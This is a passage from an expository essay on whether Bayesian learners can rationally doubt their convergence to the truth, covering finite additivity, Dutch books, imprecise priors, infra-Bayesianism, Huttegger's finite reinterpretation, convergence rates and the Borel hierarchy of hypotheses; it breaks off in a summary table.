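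A learner who drops the axiom can still be immodest about the questions Belot had in mind. Pomatto and Sandroni construct a merely finitely additive prior that gives probability one to learning whether the stream follows a law, even though no finite data can settle this. *Essays on Learning and Induction* proves that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors give probability one to converging to the truth about each hypothesis. Pomatto and Sandroni take results of this kind to mean that arrogance isn't peculiar to countable additivity. Nielsen and Stewart reply that Belot objected to a theory that requires such confidence, whereas finitely additive Bayesianism only allows it.

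Finite additivity alone still forces a learner to become confident about the near future. If the learner gives a law positive probability and the data follow it, then for any fixed number k, the learner becomes nearly certain that the next k bits will also follow the law. The probability of the law's first n bits can only fall as n grows, and it can't fall below the probability of the law itself, so it tends to a positive limit. The probability of the first n + k bits divided by that of the first n therefore tends to 1, and this ratio is the learner's probability, after n bits, that the next k will follow the law. After enough 0s, even the learner that thinks a 1 is probably still to come is almost certain that it won't come in the next million bits. Pomatto and Sandroni call this "a seed of orgulity" in every coherent view.

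### Foregone conclusions

The learner that gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a lottery for a single 1 has the further problem of knowing in advance that it will become certain of the coin. It is certain that a 1 will arrive whichever source is producing the bits, and when the first 1 arrives, at whatever position, its probability for the coin will jump to 1. So it can plan an experiment, waiting for the first 1, whose result it already knows. Statisticians call this reasoning to a foregone conclusion.

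The problem arises only when the learner waits for the first 1 without a deadline. With any fixed deadline, a 1 may not have arrived by then, and the average of the learner's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, equals its prior probability of 1/2. If the prior were countably additive, the average over all the possible positions of the first 1 would also have to equal 1/2.

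The learner can lose money on every stream this way. Suppose it pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the lottery is the source. If a 1 arrives, the learner considers the ticket worthless and will give it away. If no 1 ever arrives, the lottery wasn't the source, so the ticket is worthless. The learner loses 50 cents in either case, after at most two trades.

Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyses an example of this paradox and calls it only seemingly paradoxical. Gong and colleagues treat it as a warning that an investigator with merely finitely additive opinions may design an experiment that guarantees deception. The modest priors from Nielsen and Stewart's first construction have the same weakness. Whenever the data leave the predicted stream, the learner concludes that the ultrafilter half was wrong, although that half was certain that the data would leave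 it. The mixture with weights 0.99 and 0.01 does better because no finite string can change either weight.

### Betting against infinitely many bookmakers' tickets

That mixture is still open to the same kind of betting argument as the lottery. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee the agent a loss. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general recipe. If an event has a higher probability than the sum of the probabilities of its countably many separate cases, a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on the event and buy from the agent a bet on each case. The agent loses the difference whatever happens.

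The book against the modest learner uses a list of strings, none of which extends another. Their probabilities sum to less than 1/1000, and the streams that begin with none of them form a nowhere dense set. The construction used earlier to find a meagre set of probability one gives such a list for every countably additive prior. The twin is certain that one of these strings will occur, so the learner's probability that one will occur exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities by just under 0.01. On dollar bets, the learner loses just under one cent. Its doubt about H was also 0.01, and in this construction a larger doubt would mean a proportionately larger loss.

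De Finetti's account of fair betting allowed only finitely many bets at a time, which would exclude this book. The philosopher Vann McGee later argued that infinite books can't reveal irrationality, because one can make them against anybody. In his example, the agent bets on tosses of a fair coin and believes that the coin is fair.

- Bet 1 costs the agent £1 if the first toss is heads and pays £3 if it is tails.
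- Bet 2 costs £4 if the first toss is tails and pays £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss.
- Bet 3 costs £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss and pays £32 if it comes on the third.

The series continues in the same way, and each bet has an expected gain of £1. But whenever the first tails comes, the next bet cancels the winnings, and the agent ends up £1 down. If tails never comes, the agent loses £1 on the first bet and nothing on the others. The agent's prior is countably additive and as reasonable as any prior could be.

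Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's bets work only because the stakes grow without limit. The expected gain after n bets is £n, but the whole series is certain to lose £1, so the expected gains at finite stages don't indicate the result of the whole series. In lecture notes from 2003, the statistician David Freedman had considered infinite books in which the running total of winnings and losses stays within a fixed bound. With that restriction, a Dutch book exists against every merely finitely additive prior and against no countably additive one. Lopez-Wild concludes that merely finitely additive opinions are irrational, since they expose an agent to avoidable losses. At most one of the strings can occur, so the book against the modest learner respects Freedman's bound, and McGee's example can't be used to defend that learner.

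But *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* argues that the Dutch book argument, applied to de Finetti's theory of fair bets, would also require additivity for uncountable collections. The fair-coin learner gives every stream probability zero, so for each stream it should be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay a dollar if that stream is the actual one. Exactly one promise will fall due, so the learner is sure to lose exactly one dollar. If this Dutch book showed that the learner was irrational, nobody could rationally believe that a coin tossed forever is fair. Anyone who uses Dutch books to defend countable additivity therefore needs a reason to allow countably many bets but not uncountably many.

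Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, sides with de Finetti and argues that the betting argument for countable additivity is mistaken. He admits that rejecting the axiom has counterintuitive consequences, including one that looks like a paradox, but argues that it isn't one. For a Bayesian who wants to doubt that it will reach the truth about H, the infinite Dutch book is less worrying than a foregone conclusion. No bookmaker can place infinitely many bets, but exploiting a foregone conclusion takes only two trades, one later than the other. This is a good reason to prefer modest priors whose parts agree on all finite data.

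## Holding a set of priors instead of one

Bayesians who want to let an agent doubt that its beliefs will reach the truth can also keep countable additivity and drop the assumption that a rational agent has a single prior. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, accepts that Belot's argument works against agents with one precise prior, but argues that it doesn't extend neatly to agents who hold a set of priors. Weatherson counts this as a reason to prefer the imprecise view.

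### Belief as a set of probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, rejects imprecise beliefs but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to believe that rationality requires you to assign an exact probability, such as 54%, to the next object being toothpaste.

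On the imprecise view, a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. When evidence arrives, the agent drops any function that gave it probability zero and conditions the rest on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. The agent is certain of something only if every member gives it probability 1.

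### Two priors that expect each other to fail

One example is the learner with the two devices, the fair coin and the stopping device. Its posterior for H ("eventually all 0s") never settles when the stream has 1s at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on (the early stream) or at positions 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on (the late stream). H is false on both streams.

An agent could hold two priors. The early prior is a mixture that gives weight 0.99 to the old learner's prior and 0.01 to the early stream. The late prior is the same mixture with the late stream in place of the early one. If the early stream is the actual one, the posteriors for H change as follows.

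| Bits seen | Posterior from the early prior | Posterior from the late prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| 21 | 0.00003 | 0.57 |
| 45 | 0.000000000002 | 0.57 |

The early prior includes this stream as a possibility, so its posterior correctly goes to 0. The first bit rules out the late stream, and from then on the late prior behaves exactly like the old learner. On the late stream, the late prior's posterior converges correctly and the early prior behaves like the old learner.

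Nielsen and Stewart report that Weatherson calls a prior modest about a hypothesis if it gives positive probability to its own failure set. Lévy's theorem implies that neither of these priors is modest. But each gives probability 0.01 to the other's failure, so both give probability 0.99 to the event that both posteriors converge to the truth. The agent is therefore not certain that its whole set will reach the truth, even though all its priors are countably additive.

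An agent that holds a set of priors is still certain that at least one of them will succeed, because each prior gives probability 1 to its own success. This holds for any set of countably additive priors. On the stream with 1s at positions 3, 8, 18, 38 and so on, both posteriors keep returning to 0.57 forever, though the agent is certain that this won't happen.

The doubt also requires priors that differ in which events they give probability zero. If all the priors in a finite set give probability zero to the same events, each of them gives probability zero to every failure set, and the agent is certain that they will all reach the truth.

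In the example, the doubt disappears if the first two bits are 0s, because they rule out both special streams. The two posteriors become identical, and the agent is certain of success. The doubt lasts longer if each special stream is replaced with a device that tosses a fair coin an unknown number of times before it starts spacing the 1s by a rule. After a 1 at position m, the early prior's device then outputs m + 1 zeros before the next 1, and the late prior's device outputs m + 2. No finite string rules out either device, so the doubt never disappears, though it shrinks as long as the data look like coin tosses.

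### Whether this is the modesty Belot wanted

The answer depends partly on what the set represents. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes a standard reading on which each member is one admissible way of making the agent's indeterminate opinion precise. A statement about the agent's beliefs is then definitely true if it would be true of every agent whose prior was a single member of the set. By Lévy's theorem, every such agent is certain that its own belief about H will reach the truth. So on this reading it is definitely true that the imprecise agent is certain of this too, and Belot's complaint also applies to it.

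Weatherson's reply seems to need a different reading, on which the agent's belief is the whole set and succeeds only if every posterior converges. This reading describes the example more naturally. After 45 bits of the early stream, one of the agent's probabilities for H is almost 0 and the other is 0.57, so the agent has hardly found the truth.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent could average its priors. The equal average of the early and late priors includes both special streams as possibilities. Both priors give probability 1 to the claim that somebody who used this average as a single prior would reach the truth about H, so the agent is certain that this would work. The same is true of the average of any finite set of priors, so an agent with such a set always has a method that it can't doubt, whereas Belot's sensible person wanted to doubt even the best method available.

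A large enough set avoids this. Suppose the set has one member for every possible stream, and each member gives its own stream probability 1. No single prior succeeds on every stream, so there is no prior to which all the members give probability 1 of succeeding. The agent's certainty that some member will succeed is harmless here, because for every stream there is a member that succeeds on it. But this agent can't learn anything about H, because after any finite string, some of the remaining members give H probability 1 and others give it probability 0.

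In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot replies that Weatherson's result is encouraging but far from sufficient. A statistician can choose a prior to suit each problem, but a theory of rationality has to describe one state of opinion that covers every question. An agent can't use one set of priors to judge whether the stream encodes a rational number and another to judge whether half of its bits are 1s.

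A two-member set can meet part of this demand. Suppose the old learner's prior is open-minded about each question on a countable list. For each question, the streams on which its posterior never settles form a comeagre set, and the intersection of countably many comeagre sets is comeagre. So there are streams on which the posterior never settles for any question on the list. If the two special streams come from this intersection, each of the agent's priors gives probability 0.01 to the other failing on every question.

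### Sets that are too wide to learn

Rinard worries mainly about agents who respond to a lack of evidence by including every probability from 0 to 1 in their set of priors. In her example, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one in ten is, and you have no idea which. Each green marble you draw and put back multiplies every prior's odds on "all green" by ten. A prior that started at 1 to 1,000 reaches even odds after three green marbles, but one that started at 1 to a million is then still at 1 to 1,000. However many green marbles you draw, some priors started low enough that their probability for "all green" is still near 0, so the range never narrows, even if you leave out the endpoints 0 and 1. Rinard points out that even four billion green marbles wouldn't make you more confident that all the marbles are green than that one in ten is.

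The same thing can happen with H if the set contains every prior that divides the probability between the two devices and gives each of them some. If a prior gives the stopping device probability w, its posterior odds on H are always w/(1 − w) times the old learner's odds. Multiplying the odds by a fixed number doesn't change whether they tend to zero or grow without limit, so all these priors succeed on exactly the same streams. The agent is certain that they will all reach the truth. But they converge at such different speeds that after any finite string the range for H is still everything between 0 and 1, so the agent is also certain that its range will never narrow.

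If w is restricted to values from 1/100 to 99/100, the agent can learn. When the 1s stop, the most sceptical member of the set needs about seven more 0s than the old learner to reach the same odds. The whole range of opinions converges to the truth wherever the old learner succeeds, and the agent is certain that this will happen. By Belot's standard, such an agent is immodest. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski et al., 2018) proposes a different standard, on which modesty means that rival opinions respond to new facts and so come to agree. The members of this set do this on every stream where the old learner succeeds.

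Philosophers call the failure to learn from a very wide range of priors "belief inertia". It is different from doubt about success, because the agent with the early and late priors has some of that doubt and can still learn. Rinard also argues against the widest ranges on other grounds. Someone who knows nothing about an urn should be definitely less confident of drawing a green marble from it than from an urn known to hold only green marbles, so no prior in the set should assign probability 1 to drawing green from the unknown urn.

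She proposes instead using intervals such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 only to exclude probabilities that the agent definitely doesn't have, without claiming that every number inside the interval is admissible. If we apply that interval to "all green" in her urn, seven green marbles are enough to raise even the lowest probability to 99%.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Elga argues that imprecise beliefs fail as a guide to action. Suppose an agent's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga announces two bets and then offers them one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense.

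An agent with a single probability never has to refuse both bets, because A is favourable at any probability below 0.6 and B at any probability above 0.4. The imprecise agent's set contains probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so it seems free to refuse A and then B. A rule that makes it bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, would prevent this, but the agent would then bet exactly like someone with a precise probability, which defeats the purpose of having a range. Elga also rejects a rule that requires an agent who has refused A to plan to take B and keep to that plan. If the agent cares only about money, having refused A doesn't change what B is worth to it. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

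Several philosophers have replied, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that one kind of imprecise decision rule does forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case shows how this is possible. Bet A alone is worth −$5 at its least favourable probability in the range, and bet B alone is worth −$7.50 at its own, so the agent would refuse either bet if offered only that one. But an agent that already holds A will take B, because the two together are worth $5 at every probability. If the agent looks ahead, it will see that accepting A leads to a sure $5 and refusing A leads to nothing. It therefore accepts both because of the money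 at stake, and needs no rule about keeping to plans.

This answers the claim that no acceptable rule exists for these bets, though it doesn't settle which rule is best. According to the Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele argue that the rule Chandler favours has counterintuitive results in other problems. They defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's work on AI alignment. It combines sets of distributions with the worst-case rule, mainly to handle environments that are missing from the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy's complaint about ordinary Bayesian agents resembles Belot's. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes her as saying that they "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

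An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. For example, an agent can hypothesize that every second bit in a stream is 0 while assuming nothing about the other bits. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0, however complicated the rest of the stream is.

The worst-case rule has a problem with repeated decisions when the agent simply conditions each distribution on what it observes. Suppose an agent has two distributions, and a signal has probability 1/2 under both. If the signal comes, the agent can take a bet that loses $10 on average under distribution 1 and wins $4 on average under distribution 2. If it doesn't come, the agent receives a ticket worth $20 under distribution 1 and nothing under distribution 2.

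Before the signal, a plan to bet is worth $5 under distribution 1 and $2 under distribution 2, while a plan to refuse is worth $10 and $0. The worst-case rule favours the plan to bet, because its worst case is $2 rather than $0. After the signal, however, ordinary conditioning leaves the ticket out of the calculation. The worst case for the bet is then a loss of $10, so the agent refuses.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain. Each distribution carries an extra number that records the expected value of the possibilities the data have ruled out. In the example, distribution 1 keeps the $10 that the ticket contributed in advance, so the agent still prefers to bet. Aryal and colleagues also built a first working agent of this kind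 for simple decision problems. In an environment where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. (Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy would have earned.)

The theory's guarantees are about reward, not about reaching the truth. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers environments that are consistent with at least one of the agent's set-valued hypotheses. Roughly, for every hypothesis consistent with the environment, an agent with low regret earns on average at least the best worst-case reward achievable under that hypothesis. An agent can therefore do well without identifying the true distribution. Its rewards depend on actions and observations, and no finite number of observations settles H, so it could meet this guarantee and still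 never find out whether the 1s stop.

The guarantee also applies only if some hypothesis fits the environment. An agent could ensure this by including the set of all distributions as a hypothesis, but that hypothesis guarantees only the reward the agent could secure in the worst possible environment.

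## Judging success after long but finite runs of data

In 2015 Huttegger proposed a reply that keeps both countable additivity and the single prior, and instead reinterprets the theorem. Because nobody ever observes an infinite stream of data, he takes the theorem to be about learning from a finite number of observations, however large.

### Infinite streams as idealizations

Belot's examples, such as coin tosses or the digits of a constant of nature, could be very long finite records. Huttegger points out that convergence is uncontroversial if the record is finite. A learner who has seen all of a million bits knows the answer to every question about them, and nobody would call it arrogant to expect this. Infinite streams are a convenient approximation when there is no fixed limit on the number of observations, but they also introduce distinctions that no one could observe.

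The distinction between success and failure is one of these. Belot proved that if a learner has full support, every finite string begins some stream on which the learner fails. Huttegger adds that every finite string also begins some stream on which it succeeds. Otherwise a whole cylinder would lie in the failure set and so have probability zero, which full support rules out. So no finite record can show whether the learner succeeds or fails on the actual stream. For example, the learner with the two devices fails on H ("eventually all 0s") if the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on. But if the first 22 bits of that stream were followed by 0s forever, the learner would succeed.

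By itself, this is an equally good reason not to make too much of either the failure set or the success set.

### Counting events as the same if they differ by probability zero

To make the idea precise, Huttegger uses a structure described in 1948 by Andrey Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its standard axioms in 1933. The standard theory starts with individual streams and defines events as sets of streams. Kolmogorov thought this artificial and preferred to start with events such as "the first three bits are 110".

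Suppose we take all the streams that begin with 110 and remove just one of them, 110 followed by 0s forever. However many 0s the learner sees after 110, the data are compatible with both the original set and the reduced one. A learner with the fair-coin prior also gives the missing stream probability zero. Kolmogorov's structure, called a metric Boolean algebra, treats the two sets as a single event. It measures the distance between events A and B by

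d(A, B) = P(exactly one of A and B is true)

and identifies any two events whose distance is zero. One can still combine events with "and", "or" and "not", which is what makes it a Boolean algebra.

Under the fair-coin prior, every single stream is at distance zero from the impossible event, so the algebra doesn't contain individual streams. Mathematicians can recover them, but only with the axiom of choice, which Huttegger takes as a sign of how idealized they are. If a prior gives some streams positive probability, those streams stay in its algebra. Events that a finite number of bits can settle approximate every other event as closely as we like, as the stand-ins did in the proof of Lévy's theorem. The failure set has probability zero, so it becomes the impossible event and the success set becomes the certain one, which means that convergence to the truth has no exceptions in the algebra.

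Huttegger admits that this may look like hiding the failure set even further. He answers that the construction rests on a plausible principle, that we should treat events as the same if finite observations can't distinguish them.

However, the algebra doesn't quite follow this principle. No finite record can decide between H and its denial, yet the distance between them is 1 under every prior, because exactly one of them is always true. The algebra also depends on the learner's prior, as Huttegger accepts. H is the impossible event for the fair-coin learner but is at distance 1/2 from it for the learner with the two devices, even though both learners can make exactly the same observations.

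Belot could reply, though he is not on record as doing so, that identifying events by the learner's own probabilities assumes what is in dispute. The failure set disappears from the algebra because the learner gives it probability zero, and the complaint was that a Bayesian has no choice about this. A learner who is certain from the outset that the 1s will stop could defend itself in the same way, since "the 1s never stop" is the impossible event in its algebra.

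We could also identify events that differ by a meagre set. This keeps every distinction we can draw from finite data, because no cylinder is meagre. But if the learner is open-minded about H, its success set is meagre, so success would be identified with the impossible event. We can't choose between these two algebras by appealing to the limits of finite observation.

Huttegger's later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, describes the measure-algebra approach as explaining the worry away, "although in a principled manner", and tries a different one.

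### How wrong the learner expects to be

On the finite reading, a Bayesian who is certain of reaching the truth in the end can still doubt that it will be close to the truth at any particular stage, and it can calculate how much doubt to have. This conclusion doesn't need the algebra.

Let p be the posterior for a hypothesis after n bits, and let the error be the distance between p and the truth value. The learner thinks the hypothesis is true with probability p, in which case the error is 1 − p. It thinks the hypothesis is false with probability 1 − p, in which case the error is p. So it expects an error of

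p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Before it has seen the data, it doesn't know what p will be, so it has to average over the strings it might see:

expected error after n bits = 2 × E[p(1 − p)]

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and the learner thinks these equally likely. Before any toss, p is 0.5 and the expected error, 2p(1 − p), is 0.5. After one toss, p is 0.75 or 0.25, and the expected error is 0.375 either way. After three tosses, there is a 28/64 probability that all three agree, which makes p 27/28 or 1/28, and a 36/64 probability that they split two to one, which makes p 0.75 or 0.25. The expected error then averages about 0.24.

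The same formula applies to H and the learner with the two devices.

| Observations | Expected error about the coin's bias | Expected error about H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0009 |

The expected error never goes up, because each observation lowers it by twice the expected squared change in the posterior. The first toss of the coin moves p up or down by 0.25, so the expected error falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 2 × 0.0625 = 0.375. For a countably additive prior, the expected error tends to zero by Lévy's theorem, but in both of these examples it is positive at every finite stage.

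The expected error is also closely related to Kolmogorov's distance. Suppose the learner has to guess whether the hypothesis is true after n bits. The probability that its best guess is wrong equals the distance from the hypothesis to the nearest event that n bits can settle. This probability is at least half the expected error and at most the expected error itself. After three tosses, guessing by the majority is wrong with probability 10/64, or about 0.16.

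Bayesians can therefore be modest about every finite stage, but I doubt that this would satisfy Belot. By this measure, H soon looks easier to get right than the coin's bias, because the learner thinks the stopping device will probably stop early. If the 1s come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on, the error after 45 bits is 0.57, while the learner initially expected about 0.00000016. The learner's doubt about stage n shrinks to nothing as n grows, but Belot wanted to allow it a lasting doubt about whether the large errors will ever stop recurring.

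### How long convergence takes

A guarantee that a posterior will eventually be close to the truth isn't very informative without a deadline. If the prior is countably additive, there is always a deadline once the learner excludes a set of data streams, whose probability can be as small as the learner likes. For every margin of error, there is then a single stage from which the posterior stays within that margin on all the remaining streams. This is called almost-uniform convergence.

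Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct a merely finitely additive prior that does not converge almost uniformly, even though it gives probability one to reaching the truth about every hypothesis. For any one margin, it is enough to set aside a small collection of exceptions, but no small collection works for all margins at once. The example refutes a theorem that Michael Nielsen published in 2021. Nielsen had also argued that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors do converge almost uniformly. Khan and colleagues found a fault in his proof but proved the result in another way.

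A posterior can converge to a limit even if nobody can calculate when it will get close and stay close. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, define a rate of convergence as a function that takes a margin of error and returns a stage from which the posterior stays within that margin of its limit. They prove that, even with the fair-coin prior, for some hypotheses no program can calculate a rate.

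The proof builds such a hypothesis out of computer programs. Number all the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run each one with its own number as input. Whenever program e halts with some output t, mark out a block of e + 10 bits that starts after position t. The hypothesis is that at least one of the marked blocks consists entirely of 0s. Its probability is less than

1/2^10 + 1/2^11 + 1/2^12 + … = 1/512

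Suppose the hypothesis is false and some program can calculate a rate at which its posterior falls to zero. Then there is also a program that takes a number i and returns a stage from which the posterior stays below 1/2^(i+10). This program has a number, e. Given e as input, it halts with some output t, so a marked block of e + 10 bits starts after position t. Just before that block begins, the learner assigns probability 1/2^(e+10) to its bits all being 0, whatever the earlier bits were. The posterior at that stage is therefore at least 1/2^(e+10), which contradicts the program's output.

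The learner is more than 99.8% sure that this hypothesis is false and certain that its posterior will reach the truth, but no program can compute a deadline by which that will happen. The same argument rules out a program whose deadlines hold with only 99% probability.

The example depends on a hypothesis whose probability no program can calculate. If the prior is computable, and a program can list the finite strings that would verify the hypothesis and also calculate its probability, then it can approximate the hypothesis closely enough to work out deadlines that hold with any chosen probability below 1. A rate for the actual stream is a stronger result than these deadlines. Huttegger and colleagues show that for every stream that is random in a suitable sense, some program can calculate a rate by reading bits of that stream. But if finite data never settle the hypothesis, no single program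 can do this for all such streams, because the hypothesis could still turn out true or false whatever bits the program has read. Some random streams have a rate that a program can calculate without reading the stream, but these streams have probability zero under the fair-coin prior. The paper leaves open whether the other random streams also have such a rate.

One can always calculate a weaker kind of guarantee. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, give an explicit bound on how far one has to look to find a long stretch in which a martingale hardly moves. The bound depends only on the average size of the martingale's values and on how long and how stable the stretch should be.

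For posteriors, a simple version follows from the expected error, p(1 − p). Since this always lies between 0 and 1/4, the expected squared changes in the posterior over successive stretches of data can't add up to more than 1/4. If we divide the first 500,000 bits into 500 stretches of 1,000, the expected squared change is therefore at most 1/2,000 in at least one stretch. A standard inequality for martingales then implies that the learner gives a probability of at least 95% to its posterior staying within 0.1 of its value at the start of that stretch until the stretch ends.

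This works for every prior with full support and every hypothesis. It doesn't need countable additivity, because it involves only finitely many bits. But it guarantees only stability, and a stable posterior need not be near the truth. The finitely additive learner's posterior for H, for example, is perfectly stable because it stays at one half forever.

### Doubting that any ordinary amount of data is enough

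*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* adds structure to the standard theory, whereas the measure algebra removes some. The paper uses nonstandard numbers, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number) and unlimited numbers (larger than every ordinary number). Each stream has ν bits, where ν is an unlimited number, so it has a last bit.

The usual notion of convergence now splits into two. A posterior has limited fluctuation if it doesn't make an unlimited number of noticeable changes. It converges to the truth if it is infinitesimally close to the truth value at every unlimited stage, which means an ordinary number of observations can bring it as close as one likes. The paper proves that every Bayesian expects limited fluctuation, with probability 1 or infinitesimally less. A Bayesian expects convergence to the truth only if it thinks the unlimited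 stages will add nothing significant to what it has already learned about the hypothesis.

The paper's example is the hypothesis that the last bit is 1. The fair-coin learner's posterior stays at one half until the last bit arrives, then jumps to 0 or 1. A single jump counts as limited fluctuation, but the learner knows that no ordinary amount of data will move its posterior closer to the truth.

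H is not about a last bit, but we can construct a hypothesis that is closer to being about one. Suppose the stopping device picks the number of tosses, k, uniformly at random from 1 to ν/2, and then prints 0s. The hypothesis is that the second half of the stream is all 0s. The learner gives this device and the fair coin a probability of 1/2 each. The learner is almost certain that the device won't stop within any given ordinary number of bits, so after that many bits its posterior for the hypothesis is still infinitesimally close to 1/2. If small values of k are likely instead, as in the original example, the learner is again almost certain of converging to the truth.

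So in this framework a Bayesian may be modest but doesn't have to be, which is what Belot asked for on the permissive reading. Huttegger presents this as a defence of orthodox probability theory, since the nonstandard theory extends the standard one and leaves Lévy's theorem true. But the example suggests that using the nonstandard theory is closer to giving up countable additivity than that description implies. A random choice among ν/2 equally likely values is de Finetti's lottery with infinitesimal probabilities in place of zeros, and it produces the same doubt.

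## Which questions and which data streams allow success

The replies discussed so far change the standard theory or reinterpret its theorem. Zaffora Blando instead asks how many questions Belot's problem affects. For some kinds of question, every learner with full support succeeds on a comeagre set of data streams, so success is typical both topologically and by the learner's own probabilities. For others, a learner can be certain of success and still fail on a comeagre set. The result depends largely on how far data can settle the question.

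### A ladder of questions

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets of data streams by how many steps it takes to build them from open and closed sets. Zaffora Blando, following Kevin Kelly, treats each rank as a degree of difficulty for a learner.

The lowest ranks start with hypotheses that finite data always settle, such as "the third bit is 1". They then include hypotheses that finite data can verify but not refute, such as "a 1 appears somewhere", or refute but not verify, such as "every bit is 0".

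"The stream contains exactly one 1" is harder. No finite record can verify it, because a second 1 could always arrive, and if every bit is 0, no finite record can refute it. But a simple method that answers "true" while the record contains exactly one 1 and "false" otherwise always ends up right, and it changes its answer at most twice. A hypothesis is decidable in the limit if some method settles on the correct answer on every stream.

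H ("eventually all 0s") is not decidable in the limit, because Schulte and Juhl's demon can defeat any method. It is only verifiable in the limit, meaning that some method settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. One such method answers "true" after every 0 and "false" after every 1. It settles on "true" if the 1s stop and otherwise keeps going back to "false".

"The proportion of 1s tends to one half" is harder still. It means that *for every* margin *there is* a stage such that *at every* later stage the proportion is within that margin of one half. Each switch between "every" and "there is" makes a hypothesis one level harder.

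The ranking also covers quantities, such as a temperature whose binary digits make up the stream. A quantity is continuous if a long enough beginning of the stream always determines its value to any desired precision. It belongs to Baire class 1 if some rule can use the data so far to produce estimates that tend to the true value on every stream. One of Zaffora Blando's examples is the greatest difference between any two prices in a share's history, since the greatest difference so far can only rise towards it. Higher classes contain quantities that are harder to estimate.

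A hypothesis counts as a quantity that equals 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The hypotheses in class 1 are then exactly those decidable in the limit, including all verifiable and refutable ones. H belongs to class 2.

### Questions on which success is typical

A Bayesian's estimate of a quantity is its average value over the streams that fit the data, weighted by their probabilities. For a hypothesis, this average is the posterior probability. If the quantity is continuous, then for any margin d, the actual stream has some finite beginning such that every stream sharing it gives a value within d of the true one. Once the learner has seen that beginning, it is averaging values that all lie within d of the truth, so its estimate does too. This holds for every d, so the estimate converges to the truth.

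For this proof, the prior only has to give every beginning of the stream a positive probability, so a learner with full support succeeds on every stream.

The proof also works for a quantity that is continuous at the actual stream, even if it is discontinuous elsewhere. Baire proved that a class 1 quantity is continuous at every stream in a comeagre set. Zaffora Blando concludes that every learner with full support succeeds on a comeagre set of streams for every class 1 quantity with a finite expected value.

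A more direct argument works for hypotheses. Take a method that decides the hypothesis in the limit. If, after some string, further data could always make the method change its answer again, then on some stream it would change forever, contradicting the assumption that it settles on every stream. So every string has an extension after which the method never changes its answer, whatever comes next. Since the method is always right in the end, that extension determines whether the hypothesis is true. A learner with full support therefore succeeds on every stream that begins with such an extension, and the remaining streams form a nowhere dense set.

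If the hypothesis is "exactly one 1", a second 1 refutes it. Every learner with full support therefore succeeds on every stream with at least two 1s, and can fail only on the all-0 stream and on streams with a single 1.

The same argument shows that no prior can be open-minded, in Belot's sense, about a hypothesis that is decidable in the limit. Whatever the data so far, some continuation would settle the hypothesis permanently, after which the posterior could never cross one half again. So Belot's argument about open-minded priors never applies to these questions.

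### Questions on which it may not be

Zaffora Blando also proves that this agreement between topology and probability fails from class 2 upward. For every computable prior with full support, each of these classes contains a hypothesis for which the learner succeeds only on a meagre set of data streams.

The proof uses hypotheses that the learner is certain of from the start. For example, the fair-coin learner is always certain that the proportion of 1s will tend to one half, so it is right only on the meagre set of streams where this happens. In class 2, a similar example exists even for priors that no program can compute, because the earlier construction of a meagre set with probability one works for any countably additive prior. A learner with full support will always be certain that the stream lies in this set.

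In these examples the learner has a closed mind about the hypothesis, so they are not quite the kind Belot meant. But his kind, in which the learner is open-minded, also occurs above class 2. A learner who starts with every bias of a coin equally likely is open-minded about whether the proportion of 1s tends to a limit below one half, so its failure set for this hypothesis is comeagre.

Not every question above class 1 leads to failure on a comeagre set. Much depends on the prior.

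| Kind of hypothesis | Example | Where learners with full support succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finite data settle it | The third bit is 1 | Every stream |
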